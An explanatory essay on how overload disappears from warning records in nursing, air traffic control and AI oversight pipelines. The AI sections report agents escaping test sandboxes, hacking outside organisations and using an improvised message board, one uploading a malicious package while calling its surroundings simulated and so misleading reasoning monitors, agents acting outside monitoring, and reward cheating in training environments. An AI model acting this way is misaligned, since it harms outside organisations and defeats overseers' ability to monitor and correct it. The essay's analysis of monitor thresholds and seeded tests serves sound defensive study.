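A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check him more often, sometimes in the middle of the night, and to add optional comments to his record. She may do this before his vital signs change and before she can explain what is wrong. Rossetti and her colleagues built CONCERN, which uses machine learning to detect these patterns in the electronic record. Every hour it rates each patient's risk as low, medium or high, and the whole team can see the rating without the nurse having to phone anyone or fill in a form.

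The researchers tested CONCERN in a randomised trial between October 2020 and October 2022 and published the results in 2025. They divided 74 units at four hospitals into two equal groups, one using the score and one providing usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients who were receiving palliative care or had asked not to be resuscitated.

| | Result with CONCERN |
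|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.55%, against 0.95% with usual care |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter, or more than half a day |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |

The death rates come from NEJM Journal Watch, which calculates that the system prevented one death for every 250 patients. The percentage for length of stay comes from *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review. The remaining figures come from Rossetti, who puts the reduction in the risk of death at 35.6%.

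This is much stronger evidence than the observational studies of nurse staffing, because the researchers chose at random which units got the score. But they assigned whole units, so the groups could differ by chance more than the number of patients suggests. Rossetti is also a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results. Gleason suggests that CONCERN may have encouraged nurses to show their worry by charting it, in which case part of the benefit came from a change in nurses' behaviour.

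CONCERN identifies patients in danger rather than overloaded wards, and a shortage of nurses could make it less sensitive. The log of vital signs and CONCERN both use the times of nurses' entries, but a long gap in the log counts as a missed check, while a lack of extra entries in CONCERN suggests that nobody is worried. If two nurses are off sick and the others have no time for extra checks, the count of missed checks should rise, but CONCERN might rate a patient as low risk because his chart has no extra entries. This is an inference from how the model works, since the trial compared units with and without the score and did not compare well-staffed days with short-staffed ones.

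Automatic charting could also remove the pattern that CONCERN relies on. Suppose a nurse usually takes a patient's blood pressure twice a night, but takes it six times when she is worried. A sensor that records it every five minutes would log 96 readings in eight hours whether or not she was worried. This too is an inference, but Rossetti's slides make the related point that charting hospitals require for every patient varies too little to carry a statistical signal. Rossetti, who works at Columbia University, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses".

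Rossetti and colleagues write that monitors and software that listens to conversations are supplying more of the data in patients' records, and that this matters for building and interpreting models. They don't consider whether it could erase the signs of a nurse's worry. Rossetti also lists documenting clinicians' actions among the jobs that AI could partly take over. A hospital could keep some of the signal by marking which readings a nurse asked for, and her comments would still be informative as long as she wrote them herself.

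### Counting aircraft that fly too close together

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. If two aircraft come closer than that, it is called a *loss of separation*, and the FAA used to count it as an operational error if the controller caused it. Nearly 300 American control towers and approach facilities once relied entirely on controllers to report their own errors. Managers at the facility serving Dallas/Fort Worth deliberately recorded some of these errors as pilots' errors or as non-events, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013).

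The FAA responded by letting controllers report their errors without punishment and installing software to detect losses of separation automatically. The official count rose steeply:

| Year ending in September | Reported errors |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,234 |
| 2010 | 1,887 |
| 2011 | 1,895 |
| 2012 | 4,394 |

The last figure comes from AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed the rise in 2010 mostly to better reporting, so the more than threefold increase in these counts over three years is not good evidence that flying became that much more dangerous.

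The auditors could test that explanation because the centres that control high-altitude traffic had detected errors automatically for years. A new willingness to report would not easily explain a rise there, yet their count rose 39%, from 353 to 489. That increase accounted for 136 of the 653 additional errors in 2010. Another 147 were landings in Southern California that had been allowed under a waiver until a safety office withdrew it. The remaining 370 could reflect more errors, more reporting or both.

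After the much larger rise in 2012, the FAA pointed out that high-risk incidents had become a smaller percentage of the total. But better detection can lower that percentage by adding minor incidents to the count. If a system finds 50 serious incidents among 2,000 one year and 60 among 4,400 the next, the serious share falls from 2.5% to 1.4% even though serious incidents have increased by 20%. The number of errors in the most serious category had risen from 37 in 2009 to 55 in 2011, before the biggest jump in the total.

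The software also created a new bottleneck. At least 300 people had investigated errors part-time at their own facilities. In 2012 the FAA moved this work to three regional offices, where it had 16 investigators, and expected the software to add 600 to 900 reports a day. If all 16 worked every day and did nothing else, they would each have 9 to 13 minutes per report. The FAA planned to hire more staff. In the meantime, investigators looked only at cases where the aircraft were separated by less than 70% of the required distance.

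Moving the investigations made it harder for local managers to hide an error, but managers at many facilities worried that the regional staff did not know the local airspace. Controllers' own accounts also remained useful, because about half of the events in their confidential reports were missing from the FAA's main database of errors.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB found years of records of aircraft coming close to each other in the area. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy presented the analysis to Congress (Homendy 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

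| Record | Period | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | 2020–2024 | 18 a year |
| Cockpit warnings to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 2023–2025 | 15 a month |
| Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of an aeroplane | 2018–2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 390 a month |

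These records use different definitions of "close", so comparing them doesn't show how many events pilots failed to report. A pilot who sees a helicopter most of a mile away may have nothing to report. But some encounters were much closer. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reported a total of 15,214 encounters for the last row, including 85 in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

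The FAA even had software designed to pick out dangerous events, which flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The reviewers were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and nobody at the FAA was tracking how often helicopters and aeroplanes came close to each other. Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data at any time, and called its failure to act "stronger than an oversight", according to FlightGlobal.

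Controllers at the airport had identified the danger before the crash, so hindsight doesn't excuse the FAA, even though the important record is harder to pick out in advance when an agency has so many databases. After a helicopter and a jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route and asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused to add the marks, saying they were for hazards on the ground. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the failures to review the available data and to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, along with the placement of the route and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

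The tower had also lost a record of its workload. Until 2023, supervisors had to log when and why they combined the aeroplane and helicopter positions, which could have shown managers how often one controller was doing both jobs. The tower then dropped the requirement. On the night of the crash, one controller was handling both positions, although there were enough staff to split them. He told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier, when he had about ten aircraft. Ninety seconds before the collision he had 12. The NTSB now wants every tower to keep a log of combined positions.

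An automatic alarm sounded in the tower before the collision, but it had also sounded during 18 of the controller's radio calls in the previous half hour. Homendy cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these alarms are a nuisance, and warns that frequent false alarms may make controllers less responsive to real ones. The controller did respond to this one, by asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet.

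Sharing the data could have helped. Most helicopter operators didn't know their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and the brigade involved had no reports of near collisions in the area from its pilots. The NTSB has recommended a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of "close", so that the FAA would no longer be the only organisation able to spot a pattern.

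### Software that reads incident reports

Software could also sort the incident reports that hospital staff do write, some of which now wait weeks for someone to read them. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 reports a month, and 20 of them describe a danger caused by short staffing. Suppose also that software flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 reports. A safety manager who reads the 67 flagged reports finds 18 of the 20 that matter. If she read 67 reports at random, she would expect to find one or two.

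These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on how accurate the software is on the hospital's own reports. The software might do worst on the wards that most need help, because a nurse with no time may write "obs late, busy" where a colleague on a quieter ward writes a paragraph. To find out, people would have to read a sample of the reports the software did not flag.

Even software that read every report perfectly would have missed nearly all the serious prescribing errors at the Australian children's hospitals, because nobody had reported them. Searching patients' records for signs of harm could find more, but the results would depend on how completely staff had filled in the records.

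### When a record works as a warning

One way to judge whether a record can reveal overload is to imagine half the staff absent tomorrow. Radar would still track every aircraft. The log of vital signs would show more gaps, because the hospital's rules specify when each check is due. Staff would probably file fewer incident reports, and CONCERN might detect fewer signs of worry. A record that depends on the overloaded staff can still be useful, as the CONCERN trial showed, but managers shouldn't treat a lack of warnings in it as evidence that all is well.

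The record also has to reflect overload. The Social Security Administration logged its callback times accurately, but its headline figure counted many of those waits as zero. The vital-signs log measured delays precisely, but short staffing explained few of them. Before relying on a record to warn of overload, an organisation can test it by comparing it with staffing or demand over time, as Redfern and colleagues did.

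Someone then has to read the record and be able to act on it. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, points out that the benefit of monitoring patients may depend on every step from detection to treatment, not only on the software's accuracy. CONCERN's score went to the doctors and nurses treating the patient, who could act on it within the hour. Acting on the Washington data would have required the agency that received it to move a helicopter route it had already refused to move. The misclassified errors at Dallas/Fort Worth showed that managers who would look bad if the numbers rose are a poor choice to review them. Independent reviewers avoid that conflict of interest, but 16 people facing hundreds of extra reports a day can become overloaded themselves.

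## How overload can disappear from an AI oversight pipeline

The FAA had 16 investigators for the hundreds of reports a day it expected from its new software. AI developers have a larger version of this problem, because AI agents now do much of their work, which has to be checked. Developers use other software for most of the checking and leave a small part to people. This chain of monitors, triage and human review is an oversight pipeline. If the software passes on only as much as people can read, the reviewers will seem to be keeping up no matter how much work the agents do.

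### From an agent's action to a person's decision

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free up disk space. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder of old results.
2. An automated monitor, often another AI model, scores the action for risk. It may see only the action, or also the reasoning the agent wrote down beforehand.
3. Triage software compares the score with a threshold. It lets low-scoring actions go ahead, and blocks the others or sends them to a person.
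4. A reviewer reads what the agent wants to do and approves or rejects it.
5. If the case looks serious, she escalates it to a security or safety team that can stop the agent or cut off its access.

Other monitors work offline and read the logs afterwards. By then it is too late to block anything, but staff can still find a pattern and prevent the next case.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when something is wrong. It judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a count of completed reviews doesn't show whether oversight works. It also distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who study the system over days or weeks and redesign it. A reviewer who sees one action at a time can't easily do that longer-term work.

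### Oversight demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether oversight keeps up as AI takes over AI research. *Oversight demand* is how much checking and control the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the understanding, people and tools available to provide it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and achieved. If a day's work needs 100 hours of checking, and staff could do 60 but do only 50, the gap is 50 hours. A company can leave capacity unused, for instance to save money.

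Automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave fuller logs than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its staff wouldn't accept. Agents may make fewer errors than people as they improve, and the time they save could go into oversight. But they also produce more work to check, and their errors may be harder to spot. A company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people who know its systems well. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may use the saved time to make AI more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight. A clinic loses its slack in the same way when it fills the minutes its scribe saves with more visits.

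They suggest 14 metrics. These six bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sabotage attempts caught in experiments | Capacity | A model told to misbehave in a test may act differently in ordinary work |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, from staff surveys | Demand | Staff may play down how much they relied on AI |
| Time researchers spend checking AI's work | Oversight achieved | Hours don't measure attention |
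| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Gap | It counts only the defects that somebody finds |
| Incidents in which AI subverts real research | Demand | Incidents that AI conceals don't enter the count |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Capacity | Numbers can stay high until automation is nearly complete |

Counting defects measures the gap most directly, but Chan and colleagues think it would take companies the most effort. A company would have to tag which work came from AI, decide what counts as a defect, and define human review, which could mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

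Overload could also distort this count. Reviewers who are too busy to look closely will find fewer defects, so the count may improve as the gap widens. Hospital incident reports have the same weakness. Reading several metrics together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, would help. If agents produce twice as much work while review hours and known defects stay the same, either the agents have improved or people are checking less carefully, and the company has a reason to find out which.

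### A steady queue with twenty times as many misses

A hypothetical developer's agents perform 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 (0.1%) are harmful. A monitor flags 200 actions a day, including 90% of the harmful ones. Five reviewers divide the flags among themselves and spend 12 minutes on each, which exactly fills their eight-hour days. They stop the nine harmful actions that were flagged, but the tenth goes ahead because the monitor didn't flag it.

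The agents' work then grows to 50,000 actions a day, and the share that is harmful stays the same. At the old threshold the monitor would flag 1,000 actions, enough work for 25 reviewers, but there are still only five. The developer can raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 200, or the reviewers can work faster. Suppose the higher threshold cuts the monitor's catch rate to 60%. Suppose also that reviewers with only 2.4 minutes per flag approve 40% of the harmful actions they see.

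| | 10,000 actions | 50,000 actions, higher threshold | 50,000 actions, faster reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Actions flagged | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Minutes per review | 12 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Harmful actions the monitor misses | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful actions a reviewer approves | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 1 | 20 | 23 |
| Flags left at the end of the day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

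The reviewers clear their queue every day in all three columns. With the higher threshold, they might think the pipeline had improved, because 30 of their 200 flags are now real, up from nine, so they waste less time on false alarms. But the agents do five times as much work, and 20 times as many harmful actions go ahead.

The number of flags hasn't fallen, but flags have dropped from 2% of the agents' actions to 0.4%, while the share of actions that are harmful is unchanged. The overload is hidden because the number of flags hasn't grown in proportion to the agents' workload.

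A steady queue can also mean that the overload has really eased. If the developer installed a better monitor that caught 98% of harmful actions with 200 flags a day, only one of the 50 harmful actions would go ahead, but the reviewers' queue would be the same length as with the higher threshold. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to check actions the monitor did not flag, and random checks are slow. With the higher threshold, 20 of the 49,800 unflagged actions are harmful, so a reviewer who checked 200 of them a day would find a harmful one about once every 12 days.

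This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers have good reasons to raise a threshold, since false alarms waste time and can lead people to ignore real ones. In some designs, the threshold rises automatically. If the software sends reviewers the 200 highest-scoring actions each day, the score an action needs to reach a reviewer goes up as the agents do more.

These numbers are made up, and the size of the effect depends on how sharply a monitor's catch rate drops as the threshold rises. If a monitor gives nearly all harmful actions very high scores, raising the threshold would lower its catch rate only slightly.

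### Why approval rates stay high

The third column of the table relies on *nominal review*, which is recorded as done but is too superficial to catch errors. Two common causes are *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the second term for when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

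Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 29 are unwanted for some obvious reason and one is dangerous in a way that takes thought to see. The approval rate rounds to 97% whether a careful user approves 970 requests or a user who misses the dangerous one approves 971.

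To find out how carefully people were checking requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that blocks risky actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier let through, so using both would have been barely better than using the classifier alone.

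The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who worked fastest. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that did well. But 13.6% is so low that more careful users could block several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

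Many real users had already avoided approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or set the software to stop requesting approval for a type of command. A manager who saw fewer requests might conclude that the agents were doing less risky work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do push back when they have something worth judging. Plans come up less often than commands and give more detail about what the agent is about to do, which may be why people read them. The low rejection rate for commands may therefore depend as much on what users are asked to approve as on the users themselves.

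*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests and that the agent would follow its plan. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the tests don't cover the fault or the agent departs from its plan. Even then, the record lists the code as reviewed by a person.

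Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results, and long use of automation can erode the skills she needs for this. They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more of it, and users will then have even less reason to look closely. They give reasons to expect this loop but don't measure it.

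One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's user must authorise steps in a plan that is still unfolding. Anthropic's experiment found that people's attention fell within a session, but this doesn't settle the matter because their attention might recover after a night's sleep.

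The experiment is a bigger problem for those who want a person to approve each step. If a software classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, letting the classifier approve commands instead reduces users' work and probably makes them safer. Anthropic made classifier approval the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users now check less, so more depends on Anthropic's testing of the classifier. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with invented cases, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

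Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a reviewer can't in practice exercise independent judgement, for example because she lacks time, evidence, expertise or the authority to say no. They point out that when people approve most outputs unchanged, it could mean either that the model is good or that reviewers aren't really checking. They suggest also tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers overrule the system, and whether they catch errors planted as a test. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

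*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, calls the underlying condition *oversight saturation*. Agents act faster and in greater volume than people can review, and adding agents multiplies the work. The framework warns that saturation can begin long before any particular failure gets through. It recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, and how often reviewers escalate, overrule and catch planted errors.

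These measures would expose the hurried reviewers in the third column of the table, who spend a fifth of the usual time on each flag. They would do less to expose the raised threshold, because the queue is no older and each review takes as long as before. Reviewers overrule the agents more often, but a manager could easily conclude that the monitor was choosing better cases. Even planted errors would not reveal the higher threshold if someone put them straight into the reviewers' queue, because they would bypass the monitor.

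### How much of the work AI does at developers

In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If carefully reading a day's code took an engineer one hour in 2024, it would now take more than 45 hours. Engineers don't need to read everything with equal care, but human attention per line must have fallen steeply.

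AI also does a growing share of the research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

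People can't read all of this work, so developers depend on automated monitors. Anthropic runs its internal coding sessions with the classifier it now gives customers. In one session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, but a person approving 97% of requests might well have let them through.

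Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the best-documented case of overload at a developer. Models learn partly by practising in *training environments*, simulated tasks that reward success. If a flaw in an environment lets a model earn the reward by cheating, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic used software to check the environments, and staff decided what to do about those the software flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could remove them.

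In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put them back only after they had been fixed and had passed review again. Anthropic noticed this overload and relieved it by slowing down, so automation hadn't hidden it completely. But Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A dismissed flag leaves the queue just as a resolved one does. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers dismissed these flags because they were short of time.

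Some of the agents' work never entered a queue. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an agent that followed outdated instructions and started other agents outside the monitoring system. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. A blog analysis of the report (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that people found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

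The same risk report revealed a larger gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's platforms for giving feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous conversations and the logging of flags on those platforms. As a result, no flag from about 133 million exchanges reached a reviewer from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who judged the platforms by the number of flags would have seen no sign of a problem. Neither failure required overworked staff, but both would have made the reviewers' workload look lighter than it should have been.

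Monitors may also be getting weaker relative to the models they watch. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports that newer models do more of their problem-solving without visible reasoning and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. A weakened monitor could raise fewer flags even if its threshold hasn't changed and the agents behave no better.

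### How developers found the 2026 break-ins, and how late

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of hacking ability had got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually full account of the warnings that came first:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
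| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents found another way onto the internet |
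| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems and linked it to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and people investigated promptly. The responders fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests, much as the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed kept care going. OpenAI went further than most of those nurses by also reporting the weakness to the software's maker. But when it made the repairs in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response, who had the authority to act, did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although other staff had come across it twice.

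In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that the on-call staff were overworked. They may have had plenty of time and misjudged the danger, which is easier to recognise now than it was in June. The case is therefore weak evidence about overload, though it is good evidence that a warning can fail to produce a response. The agents also reached other parts of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

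Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the search had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

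The search also missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reported it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

| Incident | Time until the developer knew | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | About a week | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems |
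| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | About three months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth | About seven months | Collecting records for outside investigators |

Anthropic already had the evidence, but its monitoring had focused on coding agents and largely missed tests like these. For such tests, the company usually ran automated checks afterwards on only a sample of the records. Sampling is poor at finding rare events. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. The FAA likewise had years of data on aircraft passing too close together near Washington and didn't use it.

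Once Anthropic decided to look, automation let it search far more records than people could practically review. The company extended the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to review the 9.2 million records, or more than 75 years of full-time work for one person.

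Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the classifier from its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning might have made the same mistake.

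It is not publicly known how many earlier warnings Anthropic had. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone at the company or its partner noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office writes that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed this. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether staff missed warnings, saw them and did nothing, or never had any.

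### Could AI developers measure failure to rescue?

Hospitals can separate how often patients develop complications from how often those patients die. A similar measure for AI would separate how often agents start to go wrong from how often people fail to stop them:

failure to rescue for AI = runs with a recognisable warning that end in serious harm / all runs with a recognisable warning

Someone who didn't know the outcome would have to decide what counts as recognisable, because every odd log entry would look like a warning in hindsight. OpenAI's June alert would probably qualify, since responders looked into it at the time. The intrusion at Hugging Face would then count as a failure to rescue. But one case isn't enough to calculate a rate, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts ended harmlessly. Letting the test continue was a reasonable risk if 500 did, but not if only three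 did.

No developer appears to have published this rate. Anthropic's study of real coding sessions in May and June 2026 has some of the data needed to calculate it. Anthropic's safety software had flagged the sessions, and a model then graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The share was 2.4% when the automatic classifier decided which actions to allow. But the harm itself may have triggered some of the flags, and those warnings would have come too late to act on. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

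The analogy with hospitals breaks down in several places:

| | Surgical patients | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A complication that staff diagnose | Often a flag, at a threshold the developer can change |
| Bad outcome | Death, which hospitals record reliably | Harm that the victim may not notice |
| Spread | One patient's complication rarely causes another's | Agents can share methods, and copies of a model can repeat the same mistake |
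| Effect on the monitor | Patients don't interfere with it | Agents' reasoning can mislead it, and agents may gain access to it |
| Looking back | Nobody can repeat the patient's illness | Developers can search the logs and rerun the agent from any point |
| Stopping | Staff can't pause an illness | Developers can usually stop a run |

The first difference makes the rate easy to distort. A hospital can lower its rate by recording more minor complications, and a developer can do the same by lowering the threshold so that more trivial warnings are counted. The developer could limit the distortion by applying one fixed definition of a warning to both old and new logs. Hospitals can't do this with symptoms that nobody wrote down.

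Undetected harm would also lower the rate. Until August, Anthropic's January incident would have been counted as a harmless run or not counted at all.

Hospital researchers could link failure to rescue to staffing because hundreds of hospitals had different numbers of nurses and recorded deaths in much the same way. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they don't publish how many people review flags on a given day. A single developer could still compare its own busy and quiet days, as Griffiths and colleagues did with wards. But serious harms may be too rare to show a difference, so the developer might have to count a more common failure, such as a warning that nobody investigates within an hour.

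AI developers have an advantage over hospital wards in the last row of the table, because a developer without enough reviewers can run fewer agents until the reviewers catch up. A ward without enough nurses still has to look after its patients. Pausing has a drawback, since the tests that went wrong in 2026 were meant to find dangerous abilities before release. But OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the intrusion in which to pause its hacking tests, and it stopped them only briefly in early July, for repairs.

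## Ways to keep overload visible

A developer can run fewer agents until its reviewers catch up, but first somebody has to notice that the reviewers are behind. An empty queue doesn't show whether they read each case properly. The developer can check this more directly by planting a known error in a case and seeing whether the reviewers catch it.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planted errors of this kind are called *seeded test cases*, and airports have used them for years. X-ray machines at many airports add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the machine shows that it was fake, and she inspects the bag again without it. The airport records which fake threats she caught and which she missed. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, so the fake threats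 may also help screeners find real ones.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared screeners' scores on the fake threats with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real prohibited items.

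Seeded cases can also show when a heavy workload is harming the work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which checkpoint screeners detected fewer of the fake threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. Passenger queue length would not have shown this decline.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch every seeded case. If they really miss a share p of such errors, the chance that they would catch all n cases is:

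(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because a team with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use the rule for samples of more than 30.

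| Seeded cases, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true miss rate could be well below the bound. If the reviewers miss one of the 60 cases, the bound rises to about 8%.

The hypothetical developer with five reviewers and 200 flags a day could add four seeded cases a day, which would give it 60 after 15 working days. Reviewing them would take 48 minutes of the team's 40 hours of reviewing each day. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take 75 working days, but a collapse in quality would show much sooner. If the reviewers hurried and approved 40% of harmful actions, they would have a 0.6% chance of catching ten seeded cases in a row.

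The result applies to the team as a whole, and only under the conditions tested. Each of the five reviewers would see about 12 of the 60 cases, and someone who caught all 12 might still miss up to 22% of such errors. If the developer plants every case on a quiet morning, it learns nothing about how reviewers perform on busy afternoons. It should record how long the queue was when it planted each case.

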